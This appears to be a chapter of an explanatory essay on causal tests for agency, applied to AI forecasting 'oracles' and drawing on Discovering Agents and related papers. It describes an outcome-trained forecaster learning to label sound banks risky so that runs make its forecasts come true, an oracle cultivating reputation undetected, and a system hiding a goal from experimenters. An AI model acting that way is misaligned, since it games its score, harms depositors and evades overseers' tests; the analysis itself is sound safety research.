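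To deceive or pursue power, a system must do more than meet the condition. It must favour something that its answers can affect, such as its budget, its record or the fate of a bank, and choose its answers to serve that preference. Testing whether an oracle does this requires determining whether it would answer differently if its answers had different effects. Causal definitions of agency are attempts to formalise that test.

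## A causal test for agency, applied to four kinds of oracle

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed what they describe as the first formal causal definition of agents. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation it can observe.

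The definition develops Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. For example, a firm sets the price it expects to be most profitable. If it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge less. A rock can be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues count the firm as an agent and the rock's fit as an accident.

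### The mouse on the ice

In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite one with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

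Heading right can succeed in two ways. The mouse may arrive on the right and find the cheese there, or it may slip to the left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is there. Adding up the two ways for each direction gives:

P(cheese | right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A sensible mouse therefore goes right. To find out whether it goes right because of the cheese, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable in the graph a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese usually lies, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is the mouse's policy.

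Experimenters can intervene on either sort of variable. If they pick up the mouse after it has moved and put it down on the left, they set its position for that one round. The mouse had no chance to plan for this, so its policy stays the same. If they instead lower the probability of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.1 in every round, they intervene on a mechanism, and the mouse can learn of the change through repeated trials. Heading right then succeeds with probability 0.30 and heading left with 0.70, so an informed mouse switches to the left. It would also switch if the cheese still usually lay on the right but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the opposite side from the one it headed for.

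A change of policy is not enough to show agency. If developers retrain a weather forecaster on a warmer climate, its policy changes, though it isn't aiming at any kind of weather. Kenton and colleagues therefore also require the response to disappear when the system's output has no effects. If a conveyor belt carried the mouse to a random square whichever way it headed, the mouse would have no reason to change direction when the cheese moved, so it would stop responding. The weather forecaster would still respond to the climate even if nobody saw its forecasts.

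In symbols, let π(m) be the policy a system settles on once it has learned that the mechanism of some outcome is m. The system's output is a decision aimed at that outcome only if:

- π(m) ≠ π(m′) for some m and m′, while the output has its usual effects; and
- π(m) = π(m′) for every m and m′, when the output has no effects.

Another check separates what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. If a coin toss decided whether the mouse got the cheese, regardless of the mouse's position, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

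Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right agents and goals under certain assumptions. The most demanding assumptions are that agents always choose the best available policy and that experimenters can change any mechanism in a way the agents learn about. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly, so testing one would provide evidence rather than proof.

### Thermostats and the processes that make them

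Suppose someone replaces a heater with a machine that cools the room when the thermostat switches it on. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. However, its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the machine. The thermostat and its design process together do adapt, so the combination is an agent.

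Kenton and colleagues treat systems trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, in the same way. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, it will generally not respond to a change in what its actions do. The training process would have produced a different policy if that change had been present during training, so the process counts as the agent. They consider this an important insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

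In the comments on a summary of *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey objected that the causal test is not a full procedure for identifying agents, because someone must first decide what counts as a policy and which states inside a system represent its influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because it represents a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution as a thermostat does from its designers. Everitt contrasted them with "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or re-evolved, but called these thoughts half-developed.

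The distinction between proper and inherited agency is useful for judging oracles because a proper agent can find new means to its goal after its developers have stopped training it, while a system with only inherited agency can't. But a system that fails the test when considered apart from its training process may still do harm, because it will keep following whatever strategy its training produced.

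### The isolated oracle

In a causal graph of an isolated bank forecaster, no arrow leaves the forecast, because the forecast has no effects. The forecaster therefore fails the test, even though it may respond to many things, such as a change in the accounts it receives.

MacDermott and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, accept this kind of verdict. They reserve the word "agent" for systems that act, which excludes a completely paralysed person, though some would call that person an agent. They add that if Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model containing only the sprinkler and the grass, but might still have it in a model that includes his ability to walk around the garden.

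The informal definition also has another reading. It concerns what a system *would* do if its actions influenced the world differently, and this could include a change from no influence to some. On this reading, the experimenter connects the system's output to something, tells the system about the connection, and checks whether its answers adapt to it. A sealed system with goals and a working routine for pursuing them passes. Legg's passive program fails, and so does a system that, like the Weather Watchers, has preferences but no routine for acting on them.

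The formal procedure can reach either verdict, depending on which interventions the experimenter permits. It draws an arrow from one variable to another if the second responds to the first under at least one permitted setting of the other variables, including the mechanisms. If "the cable is connected" is a permitted setting, the procedure draws an arrow from the forecast to the depositors even though the cable has never been connected.

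The hypothetical reading is better for judging safety, because a seal is easy to break and people build oracles to use them. Engineers could apply it by connecting the sealed system to a simulated world and varying the effects of its answers there. If the answers changed in a way that served some outcome, that would be good evidence of agency. Unchanged answers would be weaker evidence against agency, since a capable system could hide a goal by answering the same way throughout.

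Step 3 of the oracle argument, that an oracle is not an agent, therefore holds for every isolated oracle on the first reading. On the hypothetical reading, isolation does not support step 3.

### Consulted and outcome-trained oracles

A consulted oracle fails the test on either reading if it learned only from old records and its developers trained it only to match them. Its forecasts influence depositors, but its policy would stay the same if depositors began to react differently. If its developers retrain it on older records of more fragile banks, it will forecast more failures, but it would do so whether or not anyone read the forecasts. It therefore behaves like the weather forecaster and not like the mouse.

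To apply the earlier banking figures to the outcome-trained oracle, suppose it gets a point when it forecasts "high risk" and the bank fails, or "low risk" and the bank survives. A published "high risk" forecast makes a sound bank fail 30 percent of the time, while a sound bank with a "low risk" forecast survives 95 percent of the time, so "high risk" scores 0.30 on average and "low risk" scores 0.95. Training therefore favours "low risk", which is also the honest answer.

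Now suppose depositors become so nervous that a "high risk" forecast ruins 97 percent of sound banks. "High risk" now scores 0.97 and beats "low risk" at 0.95. If training sometimes tries both answers and rewards the one that scores higher, it will teach the forecaster to call sound banks risky. If the forecasts were secret, "low risk" would score 0.95 and "high risk" 0.05, however nervous depositors were. The forecaster's policy responds to how forecasts affect banks, and the response disappears when forecasts have no effect. The forecaster and its training process together pass the test, as the mouse does.

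If the developers then freeze the forecaster and depositors calm down, it will keep rating sound banks "high risk" and will be wrong 70 percent of the time. On its own, the frozen forecaster fails the test for agency. But while depositors stay nervous, it ruins as many banks as it did during training, so its lack of agency does not protect the public.

Outcomes can also shape a system whose score does not measure them. Kenton and colleagues discuss a 2021 proposal for making content recommenders safer. A recommender rewarded for clicks may push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. The proposal would instead reward the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. The original causal diagram suggested that this removes any incentive to change the user's opinions.

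Kenton and colleagues found that the proposal's safety depends on where the user model comes from. If developers build it from records of how people reacted to past recommendations, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions will change the model and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would still be adapting to its own influence, though indirectly. An oracle scored against a simulation of depositors would have the same problem if the simulation came from records of depositors who had read its forecasts.

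### Accuracy as a goal

Adding the score to the graph changes some of these verdicts. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common arrangement in reinforcement learning, in which a critic predicts how much reward each available action would bring and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's score is −(R − Y)², where Y is its prediction for the chosen action and R is the actual reward, so closer predictions score higher. The critic only makes predictions, but the procedure classes it as an agent because its predictions adapt to whatever improves that score.

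By the same reasoning, any predictor trained for accuracy is an agent, taken together with its training, once the graph includes its score. This includes the forecaster that learned only from old records. Agency therefore seems easy to attain, but this doesn't show that such a forecaster aims at anything dangerous. Its answer affects its score only directly, while the outcome-trained forecaster's answer can also affect its score by influencing the depositors and, through them, the bank's fate. Only a system with that kind of indirect route can improve its score by changing the world. Describing accuracy as the goal of both forecasters hides this difference, which is the one that matters for safety.

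The critic also helps in analysing the oracle in a loop. According to Kenton and colleagues, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out a seemingly reasonable diagram of an actor and critic in which only the critic is an agent. Standard analysis of that diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. This is wrong, because the actor and critic together choose actions that bring more reward. Kenton and colleagues avoid the error by treating the actor as a second agent, or by treating the pair as one agent.

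In the loop, the oracle serves as the critic by identifying which transfer of funds would most help the bank, and a program serves as the actor by making the transfer. Suppose depositors start to treat emergency transfers as a sign of trouble, so that each one now hurts the bank. The next questions to the oracle include the falling balances, and a competent oracle recommends something else. Even if each part looks harmless alone, the combination is an agent because it adapts to the effects of its actions.

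The test can also miss an agent. Suppose an oracle's developers value it only for the number of questions people ask it. Users decide how many to ask based on what its answers are generally like, before they see any particular answer. The number of questions therefore depends on the oracle's policy but not on any single answer. Kenton and colleagues show that their procedure fails on games with this structure and mislabels one of the agents' decisions as chance. An oracle could therefore gain from cultivating a reputation without the procedure detecting it.

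### Compression as a test of agency

Dennett's own view is less demanding. It lets us attribute goals to a thing wherever this helps us predict its behaviour, regardless of how the thing would behave if its actions had different effects. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this view into a calculation. It defines a device as a system that an observer describes directly by its outputs for each input, and an agent as one that the observer describes by the function it optimises.

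The observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half and then applies Bayes' rule. If G is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to the observed behaviour, and V the probability that the device descriptions assign to it, then:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + V)

Within each group, a description of n bits can be weighted by 2⁻ⁿ, so that shorter descriptions count for more. Suppose the best agent description of some behaviour takes 30 bits, the best device description takes 50, and both predict the behaviour perfectly. Ignoring the other descriptions, the odds favour agency by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. This advantage is limited because a device description can consist of a general-purpose planner plus a goal, so it never needs to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner.

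The method classes a falling stone as a device, because wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is classed as an agent because "it wants to win at Go" is shorter than the long list of apparently arbitrary numbers that make up the network. In a toy world, Orseau and colleagues applied the method to a triangle moving among four balloons, comparing the four possible goals with about 280 trillion fixed rules for reacting to the nearest square. Some of the triangle's paths fitted an agent better, and others fitted a device better.

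This method would probably also classify a very accurate forecaster as an agent, because the description "it tries to be right" is much shorter than a list of its parameters. Isolating the forecaster from the outside world would not change the result, since the calculation uses only its inputs and outputs.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. First, a system with only a couple of possible behaviours, such as the mouse that goes left or right, already has a very short description, so mentioning a goal cannot shorten it. Second, because the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, it can wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. Both objections are sound, but the second is more serious for oracles, because a forecaster that starts a run by accident and one that does so to improve its record could give exactly the same answers for years.

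*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a graded measure for causal models that scores a system's behaviour against a possible goal. Such measures face a trivial solution, since any system perfectly pursues the goal of doing what it does. For example, a broken forecaster that always prints "low risk" perfectly pursues the goal of printing "low risk". Experimenters can avoid this by restricting the 2024 measure to goals about things other than the system's own actions. For an oracle, they would look for a goal about the banks, not about the text of its answers.

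### Measures based on influence

Other researchers measure agency by disturbing a system and tracing the effects. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) distinguishes agenthood from agency. A system has agenthood if it is stable enough to have an inside, an outside and a set of actions. It has agency if different actions open to it lead to different futures outside it. The paper measures agency by channel capacity, the most information about its actions that the system could pass on to later events.

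In the original banking example, setting a random bank's forecast to "high risk" instead of "low risk" raised its chance of failure from 14 to 40 percent. That gives a capacity of about 0.06 bits, where full control would be one bit. The capacity is zero for secret forecasts, and so for the isolated oracle. This measure expresses premise 1 as a number. But a frozen forecaster gets the same score whether or not its training rewarded it for causing runs, so the measure cannot distinguish a dangerous forecaster from a harmless one.

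LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) demonstrate this weakness directly in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. They scored two simple controllers on how often they matched an unpredictable signal that was either 0 or 1. One controller was set up to match the signal and the other to do the opposite. Both took in 0.53 bits about the signal, passed 0.71 bits along internally and sent out 0.53 bits. The first matched the signal 78.8 percent of the time and the second 21.2 percent. LuValle and colleagues conclude that the strength of a system's causal links does not measure agency.

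They also prove that any controller that beats chance at this task must pass information through every link, including the one from its action to the outcome. At a success rate of 78.8 percent, each link must carry at least a quarter of a bit. The proof assumes that the signal has no other route to the outcome and that no single fixed response would succeed. It supports a version of premise 1 for tasks of this kind, since nothing can regulate the outside world without affecting it. It doesn't follow that a system with no link from its action to the outcome has no goals.

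In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) measures how much a system's record of its own actions helps it predict what it observes next. Agency gain is the prediction error of a model without that record minus the error of an otherwise identical model that has it. To check that the gain comes from real effects, the experimenter hides the action from the model that has the record, while still letting the action affect the signal, and sees whether the model's error rises. A forecaster whose answers never affect its later inputs has no agency gain, but an oracle whose answers feed back into its inputs can have a large one. So can a system that acts at random and records what it did. Agency gain therefore measures whether a system can pick out its own effects, an ability that an agent may need but that does not require a goal.

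In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) studied the causes of actions rather than their effects. They evolved simulated creatures with at most eight on-off nodes that had to catch or avoid falling blocks, and traced the causes of each movement back through up to fifteen time steps. Internal nodes accounted for a larger share of the direct causes of movement in creatures with one sensor than in creatures that did the same task with two. The measure doesn't include a movement's effects, so a sealed oracle with a rich memory could score highly.

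Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, criticise all approaches that judge a system from outside, including that of Kenton and colleagues. They argue that such approaches may predict behaviour but do not explain the mechanism that starts an action, and that their results can vary with the observer's assumptions. The criticism about mechanism is only partly fair to Kenton and colleagues, whose test requires intervention and not just prediction, but the test does treat the policy as a black box. Engineers who understood how a forecaster arrives at its answers could predict what it would do under untried conditions.

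### Agency and the choice of frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer cannot say whether a system has agency without first making choices that the system itself does not determine. It starts from four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. It argues that each condition depends on one of these choices.

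The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the choice of boundary, since the stick may count as part of the person or of the surroundings. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' admission that the result depends on which variables are in the model. As for goals, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock the goal of rolling downhill, so some further principle has to separate real goals from silly ones. Finally, whether a fixed policy adapts depends on what "adapts" means, because the policy gives different outputs for different inputs but always the same output for the same input.

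This last ambiguity matters in practice for language models. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn Kenton and colleagues' definition into three graded abilities: generating actions towards an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes. They credit language models with adapting to context, because a model with frozen parameters still responds to what has come up in a conversation. Suppose a user tells a frozen bank forecaster that depositors now panic at every warning, and its forecasts change. It has not adapted if its policy is its set of parameters, but it has if its policy is the way it answers within that conversation. Experimenters would then have to find out whether it changed its forecasts to report a new risk or to bring about some result.

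*Discovering Agents* includes an appendix example that fits oracles closely. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory makes a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If all three are in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the readings, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the goal. A thermometer is about as simple as an oracle can be, yet its role depends on which variables the modeller includes, although all three graphs contain an agent. This fits Kenton's expectation, stated without proof in the comments on the summary, that simplifying a model will usually preserve whether any agency is present, but not where it is.

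Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work. Their argument shows that we must choose a frame, but not that every frame is equally good. Speed also depends on a frame. A train passenger may be at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but to predict what happens if the train hits a wall, we should use the track. Kenton and colleagues similarly advise modellers to include the things they care about and to choose variables they can clearly measure and change.

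Someone who asks whether an oracle is an agent therefore has to specify whether the system includes its training process and any program that carries out its answers, which outcomes are in the graph, and whether a sealed system is judged as it is or as it would be once connected. The answer is then a matter of fact that other experimenters can check. Without these details, neither "an oracle is not an agent" nor "every oracle is secretly an agent" is definitely true or false. Someone worried about bank runs should include the banks in the graph and count everything that shapes the forecasts as part of the system, including any training that continues after publication. Under those choices, the outcome-trained forecaster is an agent and the forecaster trained on old records is not.

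## Whether a system can learn what actions do without acting

In *Intelligence requires agency*, an excerpt from his 2023 book *Free Agents*, Kevin Mitchell argues that a system can't learn to understand causes by passive observation, because the situations that would reveal them often don't arise on their own. The system has to act on the world and see how its data change. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will not arise in systems that only receive data. They may need a robot body, or at least a simulated environment to act in.

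If Mitchell is right, nobody can build a powerful oracle that has never acted. This would disappoint people who hope to use one but reassure people who fear one, since an oracle that had never acted would know too little about causes to manipulate anyone well. Developers could let the oracle experiment, but then it would be more like an agent. Mitchell's claim is separate from premise 1, which concerns what makes something an agent, not how it acquired its knowledge.

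### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. An invented hospital illustrates them. Half of its patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. The doctors treat 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the mild ones. The chances of recovery are:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.3 |
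| Mild | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The treatment helps both severe and mild cases. But of every 100 patients, the doctors treat 40 severe cases, of whom 20 recover, and 10 mild cases, of whom 9 recover, so the recovery rate among the 50 treated patients is 0.58. Among the 50 untreated patients, 3 of the 10 severe cases and 32 of the 40 mild cases recover, a rate of 0.70. These rates are answers at the level of seeing. The treated patients do worse because the doctors mostly treat the sickest, so someone who used the rates as a guide to action would wrongly conclude that the treatment does harm.

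Questions about doing ask what would happen if the hospital treated everyone, or no one:

P(recovery | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(untreated)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 15 points, although in the raw comparison the rate is 12 points lower with treatment than without it. Severity is a confounder because it affects both treatment and recovery.

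Imagining concerns what would have happened if a case had gone differently, such as whether a severely ill woman who recovered with the treatment would have recovered without it. The treatment may rescue 20 percent of severe patients and harm none, in which case 60 percent of those who recovered with it would have recovered anyway. Or it may rescue 50 percent and harm 30 percent, and then none of them would have. Both possibilities give recovery rates of 50 percent with treatment and 30 percent without it, so even a perfect experiment would not distinguish them. Mitchell's test of preventing a suspected cause answers questions about doing, but acting does not in general answer questions about imagining either.

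### When records are enough

A statistician who never treats anyone can calculate 0.70 and 0.55 from the hospital's records, provided that they include each patient's severity. The method is to find the recovery rate at each level of severity and weight it by how common that level is:

P(recovery | do(t)) = Σ P(s) × P(recovery | t, s), summed over severities s.

This works only if the severity of the illness was fixed before the doctors decided on treatment, and if the records include every other common cause of treatment and outcome. The doctors must also have treated some, but not all, of the severe cases and some, but not all, of the mild ones. If they had treated every severe case, the records would contain nothing about how severe cases fare without treatment.

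If the records omit severity, collecting more of them doesn't help. They contain only the facts that half the patients were treated, and that 58 percent of treated patients and 70 percent of untreated patients recovered. A hospital that assigns a harmful treatment by coin toss could produce the same records, and there the treatment really would lower recovery from 70 to 58 percent.

Recording severity isn't always enough. Suppose a second hospital assigns treatment by coin toss, and the treatment affects how severe the illness becomes. Eighty percent of treated patients become severe cases, against 20 percent of untreated ones, and recovery then follows the table above. Its records would match the original hospital's exactly, but the recovery rate would be 0.58 if everyone were treated and 0.70 if no one were. To tell the two hospitals apart, the statistician must know whether severity came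 before or after treatment, which a column of dates would show.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites the causal hierarchy theorem, a general result that even complete observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about what actions do. This supports Mitchell up to a point. But such data may still answer some of these questions, and assumptions about the order of events or about what causes what can make more of them answerable. The theorem also concerns the kind of data, not who collected it. If a hospital intervenes by running a proper trial and publishes the results, anyone who reads them can learn what the treatment does without intervening themselves.

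### A model's own outputs as evidence

A system that learned from other people's actions can still go wrong once its own outputs become part of the history it predicts from. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a simple game. One of two closed boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model that learns from many such games, without data on where the prize was, will correctly predict that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

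Now the model has to choose, and it picks box 1 at random and predicts what is inside. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty, though the true chance is one half. The expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is because the prize's location influenced it, but the location did not influence the model's choice. Treating the model's choice as an intervention, do(box 1), removes the arrow from the location to the choice and gives the right answer of one half. This correction is a calculation that requires the right causal graph but no experiment.

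The error can persist even when evidence comes in against it. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best lever 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a model's first pull is lever 3, and it wins nothing. At the start, lever 3 had a 20 percent chance of being the best. The chance after the loss should be:

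0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.08

A model that counts its own pull as if the expert had made it gets a different result:

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

Losing therefore makes this model *more* confident in lever 3. In two of three sample runs of twenty pulls, models of this kind settled on a wrong lever, and in one run the model pulled the same wrong lever 19 times and won only five times. In the three runs where the model treated its past pulls as interventions, it ended up mostly on the best lever. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

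Language models can make the same error. People write for reasons that their text may not state, so a model trained on that text learns to treat sentences as evidence of those reasons, but sentences the model wrote itself are not such evidence. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers again. They expect the error to do little harm when the rest of the conversation reveals the hidden facts. An oracle avoids the problem if it answers one question and never sees its earlier answers, but not if it writes out long chains of reasoning.

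Ortega and colleagues also propose a way to train the repair into a model, called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do and then takes its own action. The expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and training penalises the model if it gave the expert's action a low probability. This requires an expert who is available throughout. Ortega and colleagues regard the problem as open when the model has only recordings to learn from. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a game where the prize was elsewhere. A larger collection of recordings would not help. This limits passive learning only when the expert acts on information that the recordings leave out.

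### What competence implies about causal knowledge

Several theorems connect causal knowledge with competence, and people sometimes wrongly cite them as proof that a system must act to gain this knowledge. Richens and Everitt proved that a system which decides well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it. The changes are interventions, such as moving the objects in an image or giving a ward's patients a new drug. Regret measures how far the system's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If regret is zero under every mixture of a large class of interventions, an observer can reconstruct the relevant causal graph and its probabilities from the decisions alone in almost all environments. Small regret leads to small errors in the reconstruction.

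Yes-or-no answers can reveal a recovery rate. Suppose a forecaster can only answer yes or no to whether a patient will recover, and it scores a point for each correct answer. An examiner tells it that the hospital will treat a randomly chosen fraction q of patients, and that something will prevent all the others from recovering. If the forecaster doesn't know which group a patient is in, its best answer is "yes" once 0.70 × q exceeds 0.5, so a good forecaster switches from "no" to "yes" at q = 0.714. The examiner can work out from this that the recovery rate under treatment is 0.5 / 0.714, or 0.70. A forecaster that used the raw figure of 0.58 would not switch until q reached 0.862.

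This forecaster does not have to affect any patient. The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision does not influence the environment, such as classification and other kinds of prediction, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further. It therefore applies to an isolated oracle. An oracle that answers well under all these interventions has a causal model, even if it has never intervened itself.

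The theorem shows that a system that makes good decisions under such changes must have learned a causal model. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for making good decisions under these changes. Neither result implies that the system learned its model by acting. Richens and Everitt do point out that no system can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Mitchell's conclusion would follow from this only if passively received data always left the model undetermined, and the hospital records that include severity are a counterexample.

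Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied systems that do act. Their agents pursue goals made up of several steps, in an environment they can fully observe. If an agent reaches goals of up to n steps with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its choices determine each transition probability P (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state) with an error of at most:

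√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. Richens and colleagues tested the idea in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on recordings of random actions and then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, which shows that the agents had learned what actions do from those recordings. The errors shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

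The same paper proves that an agent which optimises only for the immediate result need not contain a world model. An oracle that gives one answer at a time can still need one, because even a brief forecast of what a treatment will do over five years requires a model of those years. Richens and colleagues themselves describe passive oracles as essentially world models.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the assumptions. The agent need only be competent on average, its choices may be partly random, and it may see only part of its environment. The proof turns predictions into bets. Suppose one side of a bet wins 75 percent of the time. An agent whose chance of success is at least 90 percent of the best possible can back the wrong side at most 15 percent of the time, so its bets show which outcome it treats as more likely. Nayebi shows that, in fully observed environments,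 one can recover the effects of actions from such bets but not, in general, the answers to questions about imagining. Nayebi also notes that a theorem of this kind cannot establish that an agent tracks distinctions its tasks never test.

### Learning from other people's interventions

Much of the text that language models are trained on describes the results of people's actions, including drug trials, repair manuals and accounts of failed businesses. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) observes that scientific text is full of causal claims by people who understood the systems they were writing about. A language model can learn regularities in how people state those claims, and so learn real causal structure without running an experiment.

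In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that passive training can teach a model to discover causal links that were absent from its training data. They generated small systems of five linked variables, A to E. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what changed, and then chose the intervention that would best raise a target variable. They trained a model only to imitate recordings of this expert. D never influenced E in the recordings, but in the test systems E depended most strongly on a path through D. When the model was allowed to experiment on the test systems, it discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations.

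In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered at a time, the model also learned to experiment on just the relevant ones, including when those five formed a combination it had never seen. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, picked up similar strategies from a few worked examples with explanations. Passive training was therefore enough to learn how to experiment, but the model still had to intervene to find the links in a new system. These results are compatible with those of Ortega and colleagues because this expert had no secret information and worked out each system by experiments that the recordings showed in full.

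Real demonstrators often have hidden reasons for what they do. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns to accelerate when the car beside it moves, although the actual reason to accelerate is a green light. They recorded simulated agents that followed an expert policy but acted at random in a fraction σ of cases, then trained models on the recordings. The more random the actions, the more accurately the models learned how the environment worked. More randomness also cut prediction error by up to a factor of a hundred when other agents behaved in hostile ways that were absent from the recordings. Among 1,240 trained models, the amount of randomness explained the apparent benefit of having a better causal graph.

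The hospital example shows why this works even if the records omit severity. Suppose the doctors decide by coin toss in half of all cases and otherwise decide as before. They now treat 65 percent of severe cases and 35 percent of mild ones. The raw recovery rates become 0.64 for treated patients and 0.625 for untreated ones, so the treatment no longer looks harmful. If the doctors always toss a coin, the raw rates equal the true ones, 0.70 and 0.55. The data become more informative because the doctors act less predictably, even though the statistician does nothing differently.

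Good evidence doesn't help a system that gives it too little weight. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small language models on artificial worlds in which, as in the hospital, a hidden common cause makes a helpful factor look harmful. Each test gave a model four records and asked what would happen if someone set the factor to a given value. With records of interventions, the model got the direction of the effect right in 41 of 50 worlds. With purely observational records, a model got it right in 7 and backwards in 29. That failure is not very surprising, because such records can't determine the direction when the common cause is hidden.

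The results with mixed records are more worrying. Given two observational and two interventional records, a model got the direction right in 18 worlds and reversed it in 19. When Xun deleted the observational records, the same model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds, so it could use the interventional evidence, but the correlations had misled it. A larger model, with nearly a billion parameters instead of 26 million, still reversed the direction much more often with mixed records (about 32 percent) than with interventional records alone (6 percent). But it also did worse than the smaller model on interventional records alone, getting only 14 of 50 worlds right, mostly because its answers barely changed with the factor. These models are tiny by commercial standards and saw only artificial data, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to large language models.

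*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes models trained on interventions in a vast number of simulated worlds. In each round, the training program generates a causal system, produces ordinary observations from it and simulates an intervention. The model learns to predict the result of the intervention from the observations. After training, it can estimate the effect of a real treatment from observational data alone. Do-PFN, a 2025 system by Robertson and colleagues that Xun cites, takes this approach. The causal hierarchy theorem still applies, because the estimates depend on assumptions built into the choice of simulated worlds. If these worlds never include hidden causes like severity, the model may be confidently wrong about a hospital that has one.

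A system can also learn causes from the order of events, without intervening. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, solely to forecast several linked quantities over time. They then measured how strongly each forecast depended on each past value and drew a causal graph from the strongest dependencies. In simulations, this method matched or beat specialised methods for finding causes. They also prove that such dependencies identify the true graph if, among other things, no hidden factor creates false links and no cause acts instantly. In economic and medical records, hidden factors often do create false links.

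### Brains that act and models that predict

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts language models with brains. Brains evolved to control behaviour, and they predict because prediction improves control. Language models first learn to predict text, and developers add control afterwards by connecting them to tools. The paper treats this order as partly an advantage, because human text and code already contain the results of people's trial and error. A model that learns from them starts with methods that would be very hard for it to discover by itself.

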